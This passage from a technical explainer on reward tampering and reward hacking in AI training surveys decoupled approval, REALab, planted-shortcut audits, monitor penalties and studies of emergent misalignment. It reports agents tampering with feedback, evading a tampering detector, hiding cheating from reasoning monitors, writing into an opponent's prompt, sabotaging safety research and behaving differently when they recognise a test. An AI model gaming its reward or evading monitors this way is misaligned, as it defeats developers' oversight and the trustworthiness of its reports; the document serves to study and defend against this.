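| Work | Button | 0 |
| Button | Work | 6 |
| Button | Button | 5 |

If the agent chooses each option half the time, queries about work receive 3.5 on average and queries about the button receive 2.5, so the difference is still 1. More generally, if the agent presses the button with probability *b*, the averages are 1 + 5*b* and 5*b*, which differ by 1 for every value of *b*.

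In the policy gradient, let δ(*k*) be the supervisor's rating of query *k*, and *c* the amount that the action taken adds to it. Because the action and the query are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because of the same cancellation that keeps the database design from favouring any particular closing message. The cancellation holds only on average, so a large *c* still makes individual updates noisier.

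Q-learning needs a further correction because its estimates combine ratings from different stages of training. When the agent presses the button often, it also asks about the button often, so the button accumulates inflated ratings. To correct this, Uesato and colleagues made updates smaller for actions that the agent was more likely to query. They tested the correction in a world with approvals of 1 and 0 and a corruption of 10. With it, the agent favoured the right action for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, the agent did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling, in none.

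### Tampering rates in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which an agent can tamper with its feedback by moving objects. The distance between two blocks stores each feedback value. Moving one block changes the next reading, and moving the other shifts all later readings.

In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each, then opened a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Some agents received their feedback directly instead of through the blocks, so they couldn't alter it.

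| Training method | Could alter its feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Yes | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | Yes | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Yes | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | Yes | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Yes | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Yes | 18% | 13.4 |
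| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Yes | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards | No | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | No | 2% | 14.4 |
| Imitating demonstrations (two variants) | No | 8% | 14.0 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. The agent with protected rewards, which gained nothing from moving the blocks, also had a rate of 6%, so this is probably the rate of accidental contact.

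Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval rather than decoupling. An approval agent considers only the next rating, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. Without decoupling, the approval agents mostly collected apples and tampered when their route took them past a block. In a second task, where the supervisor also penalised tampering, the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

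The tampering detector failed for a different reason. Before the agent trained against it, the detector caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. The agent in training learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't require anyone to recognise tampering, since the supervisor in the main task made no attempt to penalise it.

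However, the experiments used an excellent supervisor. The ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from protected rewards, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The results are also averages of only two training runs per method.

### When the corruption depends on what is judged

The guarantee holds only if the action adds the same amount to the rating of every query. REALab hardly tests this requirement because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, moving the blocks can shift the feedback as a whole but can't permanently raise it for specific actions only.

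An agent can influence its feedback by writing a report that makes careless work look good. Suppose the supervisor would rate careful work 1 and careless work 0, but the report adds 5 to the rating of careless work and nothing to the rating of careful work. If the agent writes such a report with probability *b*, the average rating across queries is 1 for careful work and 5*b* for careless work. Careless work has the higher average rating once *b* exceeds 20%.

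Decoupling still helps in this example if the agent rarely writes such reports at the start, whereas ordinary training would reinforce them however rare they were. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the method may work despite "self-aggrandizing actions" if they are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work. Rare reports do more harm if the supervisor remembers them, because a single report can then inflate every later rating of careless work.

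The assumption is even less plausible for language models, because the query is a text that the supervisor reads. If the agent proposes a closing message such as "refund processed", that message can persuade the judge regardless of what other action the agent takes. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning made judges accept more failed work, even though the agent's actions and their results stayed the same. An agent that grades itself is the extreme case, because its grade raises the reward only for the answer being graded.

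Decoupled approval also conflicts with grounded rewards. A state check can't be used on a query that the agent never carried out, so the supervisor has to predict what would have happened. A designer could run the query in a separate copy of the environment and check the result there, but the agent could then tamper with the check in that copy.

### Later work on language models and reports

*MONA* (2025) keeps approval and one-step optimisation, and leaves feedback about real outcomes out of the reward. This removes the incentive to take an early step whose only benefit is to make later reward hacking possible, but the agent still has an incentive to make a single step look better than it is.

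*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) addresses false reports by basing the training measure on the state of the person the agent is supposed to help. For the refund agent, that would be the customer's bank balance instead of their stated satisfaction. The paper also proves an upper limit on the share of the training signal that can come from reports. But the proof covers a small finite model in which the agent has already worked out who needs what. A language model would have to infer this from text.

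*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the argument about indistinguishable worlds to language models trained on verdicts from a fixed checking program. It proves that the full training record, including prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients, looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. No monitor that relies on this record alone can therefore reliably detect the errors. A person who knows the task might spot them by reading the responses, but they would be using knowledge of what is correct that isn't in the record.

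The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted responses and make the wrong ones less likely. Each update is adjusted so that this correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so any probability taken from the wrong responses goes to correct ones.

In the experiment, a small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the program that scored it checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong in the earlier ones. After ordinary training, the program accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct responses was 95.2% when training included audits of a quarter of the accepted responses, and 97.2% when it included audits of all of them. The audits never made mistakes, and the researchers had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of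 the examples exploited the weak check. The result therefore shows that partial audits can reverse reward hacking, but not how many audits a real task would need.

Outside evidence may help less if a model has to interpret it without further training. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, described a two-button game to several language models. After four rounds, the payouts might have changed, the scorekeeper might have started lying, or both, and the reported scores alone could not show which. Each prompt also contained one independently verified result, which was enough to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest.

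Qwen2.5-72B recognised a lying scorekeeper every time, but it also judged an honest one to be lying in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. When the prompt stated what had happened, it always answered correctly. The models tested date from 2024 and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first, so newer models that can reason may do better.

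## Testing a reward before and during training

The theorems about corrupted feedback depend on assumptions that designers can rarely confirm, so designers also have to look for flaws in the reward directly. They do this before training by running agents whose correct reward is known in advance, and during training by comparing the reward with a second check that training never uses.

### Three agents that should earn little

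An agent that does nothing gives a baseline pass rate. If the fare rules forbid a refund in 40 of the refund agent's 200 training requests, the do-nothing agent should pass 20% of the time. If it passes more often, the script may be counting a missing record or a crashed query as a pass.

The next agent also calls no tools, but it writes "refund processed" every time. Both agents leave the database in the same state, so any difference in their average reward must come from the message:

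$$\text{effect of the claim}=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{claim only}]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{do nothing}]$$

The effect is 20% − 20% = 0 under the database design and 100% − 0% = 100% under the message design. This comparison works even when a model judge sets the reward and there is no formula to inspect. But a judge may give no credit for a claim with no work behind it and still give credit for one that follows a plausible attempt. The designer should therefore also score failed attempts that contain real tool calls, once with their original closing messages and once with confident ones.

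The last agent has instructions to earn full reward without issuing a correct refund. It has the same tools as the agent in training, and it can see the script's source code, which speeds up its search. A person then reads every attempt that passes.

The choice of test model matters because if a single model finds no shortcut, the reason may be the model rather than the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS models carried the cheating over to other problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

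This test can also miss a shortcut by chance. If the agent finds nothing in 60 attempts, its true rate of finding a shortcut could still be almost 5%. A training run with 256 attempts per step would find a one-in-a-thousand shortcut about once every four steps.

### Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts

Reading every pass takes time, but the designer can avoid much of it by using tasks that have no honest solution, as in ImpossibleBench, because any pass on them is false. For the refund agent, this could be a request about a booking for which the refund tool always returns an error. Such tasks belong in the audit and not in the training set, where the agent could earn reward on them only by cheating.

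Anthropic added a task of this kind to its pre-release tests after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a practice system to find hidden text. The exercise is misconfigured and has no solution within the systems the agent is allowed to attack.

The designer can also plant a shortcut and record whether agents use it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with TextArena, a collection of text games such as Wordle and Battleship. They added a simulated file system to each game and hid up to two of four shortcuts in it:

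- **A hidden solution**: a file contains the answer that the agent should work out.
- **A bug**: the game's source code has a flaw that the agent can exploit.
- **The opponent's instructions**: a file reveals what the other player's prompt says.
- **Access to the opponent**: whatever the agent writes in a certain file appears in the other player's prompt.

Each shortcut has a function *h*(*o*, *a*), which is 1 if action *a* after observation *o* uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise, so the software can detect shortcut use without a judge. The table shows how often some of the twelve models used each shortcut at least once in a series of three games.

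| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Wrote to the opponent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A model that ignored one shortcut often used another, so an audit needs to include several kinds of shortcut. The individual figures are rough because each model played only five series of each game, which makes about 25 series for the bug.

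Roth and colleagues also varied the conditions for five models. Most cheated more as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under the threat.

Short tests can miss cheating. When models played series of ten Wordle games, they often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. An audit therefore has to let agents work for as long as they will in training.

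These rates probably include some agents that opened the hidden file out of curiosity. The software counts any reading of the file as cheating, even if the agent never uses the answer, and under the ordinary instructions the agents knew only the rules of the game.

Planted shortcuts also can't reveal flaws that the designer doesn't know about. They are more useful for tracking whether an agent is learning to look for shortcuts. For the refund agent, the designer could leave a file of expected records in a readable folder, run these test episodes every few hundred training steps, and log each time the agent opens the file. The designer must not train the agent on the results, or it may learn to avoid the planted file while still using other shortcuts.

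### A second check during training

The second check should use evidence that the reward doesn't use. For refunds, a reviewer could compare the payment provider's record with the fare rules. Reviewing every episode this way takes too long, but a random sample of the passed episodes is enough to estimate the false-pass rate.

Suppose the reviewer examines 200 passed episodes and rejects 30. The estimated false-pass rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 20%:

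$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.15\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.85}{200}}\approx0.15\pm0.05$$

A sample of 800 would halve the width of the interval. With 200 episodes each time, the designer can usually tell a rise from 15% to 25% apart from chance, but not a rise from 15% to 20%. A smaller sample of rejected episodes is also worth checking to see how often the script rejects good work.

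A single estimate gives little information about where training is heading, so the next table follows an imaginary run over time. The last column is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passes that survive the second check.

| Training step | Episodes that pass | False passes among them | Refunds that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 100 | 60% | 15% | 51% |
| 200 | 75% | 32% | 51% |
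| 300 | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The observed reward rises throughout, but the agent stops improving at step 100 and later gets worse. A designer can reasonably use the second check to decide to stop at step 100, but the check becomes less independent each time the designer uses it to choose between versions. For the final assessment, the designer needs evidence that wasn't used to make those choices.

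Several changes during training justify reading episodes immediately, without waiting for the next sample:

- **The reward rises while the second check stays flat or falls.**
- **The reward jumps suddenly**, or rises on one benchmark but not on similar ones, as in Poolside's case.
- **Episodes become much shorter or longer**, because many shortcuts need fewer steps and some judges favour long answers.
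- **The agent gives nearly the same output** whatever the request.
- **The agent opens files or calls tools that the task doesn't need**, including planted ones.
- **A monitor raises fewer alarms**, but the second check finds as many false passes as before.

None of these proves cheating. An agent that becomes more skilled also takes fewer steps, for example.

### How well different detection methods work

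*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating by coding agents. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, a test script and most of the test cases, and could edit all of them. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

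In nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem description. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). Agents cheated on 22 to 44% of these problems (two to four of the nine) and on 0.7 to 2.1% of the other 145 (one to three), so the comparison covers few cases.

| Method | What it flagged | Main weakness |
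|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 solutions that passed only the visible tests: 7 cheats, 3 partial solutions and 4 honest errors | Missed about half of the cheats |
| File-edit detection | 1 edit and 5 deletions of the test script, none of which produced an undeserved pass | Cannot see stored answers in the solution |
| Model judge (GPT-5) | 10 of 12 cheats by Codex and Claude Code | 3 false alarms among the other 296 solutions |

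The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so both could have the same gaps. Three partial solutions by Claude Code passed every test. Such solutions might try all possibilities for small inputs and print 0 for large ones. Some cheats that the held-out tests missed also failed the visible tests. These would earn nothing from a reward that requires every test to pass, so they matter less when checking a reward than when studying cheating.

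The most recent judges made at most one error on the 145 clear problems. But people reviewed only the solutions that an automatic method had flagged, plus a few others as spot checks. If every method missed a cheat, the study probably counted it as honest work, so the true miss rate may be higher.

These judges did far better than Advani's, which often accepted confident closing messages as evidence. A judge in EvilGenie received only the problem and the final solution, without the agent's account of its work. It could also assess the solution directly, because stored answers are visible in the code, whereas Advani's judges had to work out the final state of a database from a list of tool calls.

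The errors fit this explanation. GPT-5 missed two cheats that matched faulty test cases. It had no access to those test cases, so the wrong code looked like an honest mistake.

Short contest programs are also easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues report that judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on larger software projects. They also cite METR's tests on longer tasks, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.3% of attempts. The detector missed 16.7% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts. At these rates, it would catch about 19 of 23 cheats in 1,000 attempts but raise about 45 false alarms. Most flags would be wrong, so a person should confirm them before anyone draws conclusions about the reward.

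An audit can log file edits in every episode because logging them takes almost no effort. It can also run held-out tests on every coding episode, which gives a judge a shorter list to examine. The judge is most useful when it reads the finished work and the evidence from the environment without the agent's claims.

### When a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

Once a monitor can detect cheating, an obvious next step is to penalise whatever it detects. The observed reward then becomes

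$$\tilde R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda M$$

where *M* is the monitor's suspicion and λ the size of the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by changing what the monitor reads. If the monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, it depends on text that the agent controls, much like the message design. An agent that openly plans a shortcut then earns less than one that takes it silently.

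Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes measurements of this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

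Someone who counted those terms would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the 26% increase reflects the number of cheats, cheats that the model did not mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This makes the penalty a likely cause of the drop in mentions, although the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

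Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report more hopeful but still mixed results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, which wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the monitors could examine only its answers or internal activations. Their programming tasks had the same rewards (0.5 for code that ran and another 3 for passing the tests) and the same loophole as Wu and Tang's.

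Simple penalties failed in most runs, whether they came from a model judge or from a probe. The model learned to make its cheating look innocent. Under a judge, 29% of cheats included explanations after the code and 21% included printed, labelled test results, compared with 5% for each without a judge. These features were only weakly related to the judge's errors, so they explain a small part of the evasion. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs the researchers examined. Three other judges not used in training also became about a third less accurate, so a second monitor is not necessarily an independent check.

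The arithmetic shows why a penalty could work in principle. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, makes its errors at random, and subtracts 3 when it suspects cheating. When the model solves about 35% of problems honestly,

$$\text{cheating: }3.5-0.9\times3=0.8\qquad\text{honest work: }0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$$

By this calculation, honest work earns more as long as the monitor is right more than about 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by randomly reversing correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% or even 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The real monitors' errors followed patterns that the model could learn, so their accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would do.

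The researchers found several changes that helped:

- **Stronger judges.** After training with the strongest of four judges, the model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the judge used in most experiments.
- **More sensitive monitors.** Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the model from cheating. But with a doubled penalty that grew with the monitor's suspicion, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.
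- **Dropping suspicious attempts instead of penalising them.** With probes, this stopped the model from shifting its activations to avoid detection, but it could still cheat in ways that the probe had never recognised.
- **Easier problems.** Without any monitor, 60% of runs on an easy training set ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hard one.

The researchers then combined these changes in two other environments. In one, a medical chatbot could earn a partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Agreement with wrong diagnoses fell by about 23 percentage points, to the same level as in training without the loophole. In the other, a model that wrote biographies could earn more by inventing facts. An improved judge removed the problem, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

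Google's result is compatible with these experiments. Google penalised the model's reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by staying silent, whereas Wong and colleagues penalised the finished answer, which the model had to change in some way. The successes are limited because the experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring does not replace careful design of the environment. They also cite evidence that penalising only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less open.

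The safest arrangement keeps at least one monitor out of the reward, especially one that reads the agent's reasoning. That monitor can alert the designer to a flaw in the check, which the designer can then repair. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) offers another tool for this purpose. The company found an internal signal that accompanies cheating and built probes to detect it. The experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest that such a probe could become unreliable if its output also set the reward.

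Reading an agent's reasoning may become less useful even without such penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also found that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening.

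### What an unnoticed flaw can teach

A flawed reward may do more than teach one shortcut. In a November 2025 study summarised by Rogero, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model could end the program with a success code before the tests ran, overwrite the reported results, or redefine equality, as some agents did in ImpossibleBench. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a later replication, used the same three exploits.

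Anthropic's model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to. When researchers used it as a coding assistant, it tried to sabotage the study's own code.

Further training on people's ratings of chat responses made the model behave well in conversations, but not in more complex tasks. A test of only conversations would have missed the remaining problem.

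Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. During training, the instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable, so a model that cheats is following its instructions instead of defying them. According to Rogero, researchers do not fully understand why this works, and later work has found gaps in the protection. Inoculation prompting also does not fix the reward, so training still reinforces cheating. Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several.

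A model may also learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. An ordinary test can't show this when the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two in a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research:

1. They wrote documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
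2. They wrote a second set of documents that claimed the reverse.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised something to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking the promise.

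| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could look very honest, but only if it believed that honesty earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. They also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat. On average, the original shifted 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the trained version shifted 86 points.

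These results do not show how the released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training. The gpt-oss-120b experiment is more relevant to flawed rewards because it compares the same model with and without training to cheat.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Because the researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, the experiment shows what a model can learn from many flaws together, but not how a single overlooked flaw would affect it.

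### Agents that recognise a test

Anthropic's model behaved well in tests without a clear grader. This is a problem for audits, because their results may depend on whether the agent expects to be scored and what it expects the scorer to favor.

Some models can also recognise a test of this tendency. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that noticed a stated grader preference, identified it as a trap, and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples do not show how common such behaviour is. They are one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

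An agent that recognises a planted shortcut could leave it alone for the same reason, then use a similar one in training. A low rate of using planted shortcuts is therefore weaker evidence than a high rate. This is less of a problem for the agents instructed to find shortcuts, because they have no reason to hide what they find as long as they follow those instructions.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not detect the severe misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents, and says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult.

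To reduce this problem, a designer can make audit tasks resemble ordinary ones, with the same tools, instructions and length. Random samples of real training episodes are better still, because the agent can't tell which ones a reviewer will examine. These samples show what the agent does when it expects a reward, which is the behaviour that training reinforces. The agent could behave differently after training, when it may believe that nobody is checking, so the sampling has to continue then.
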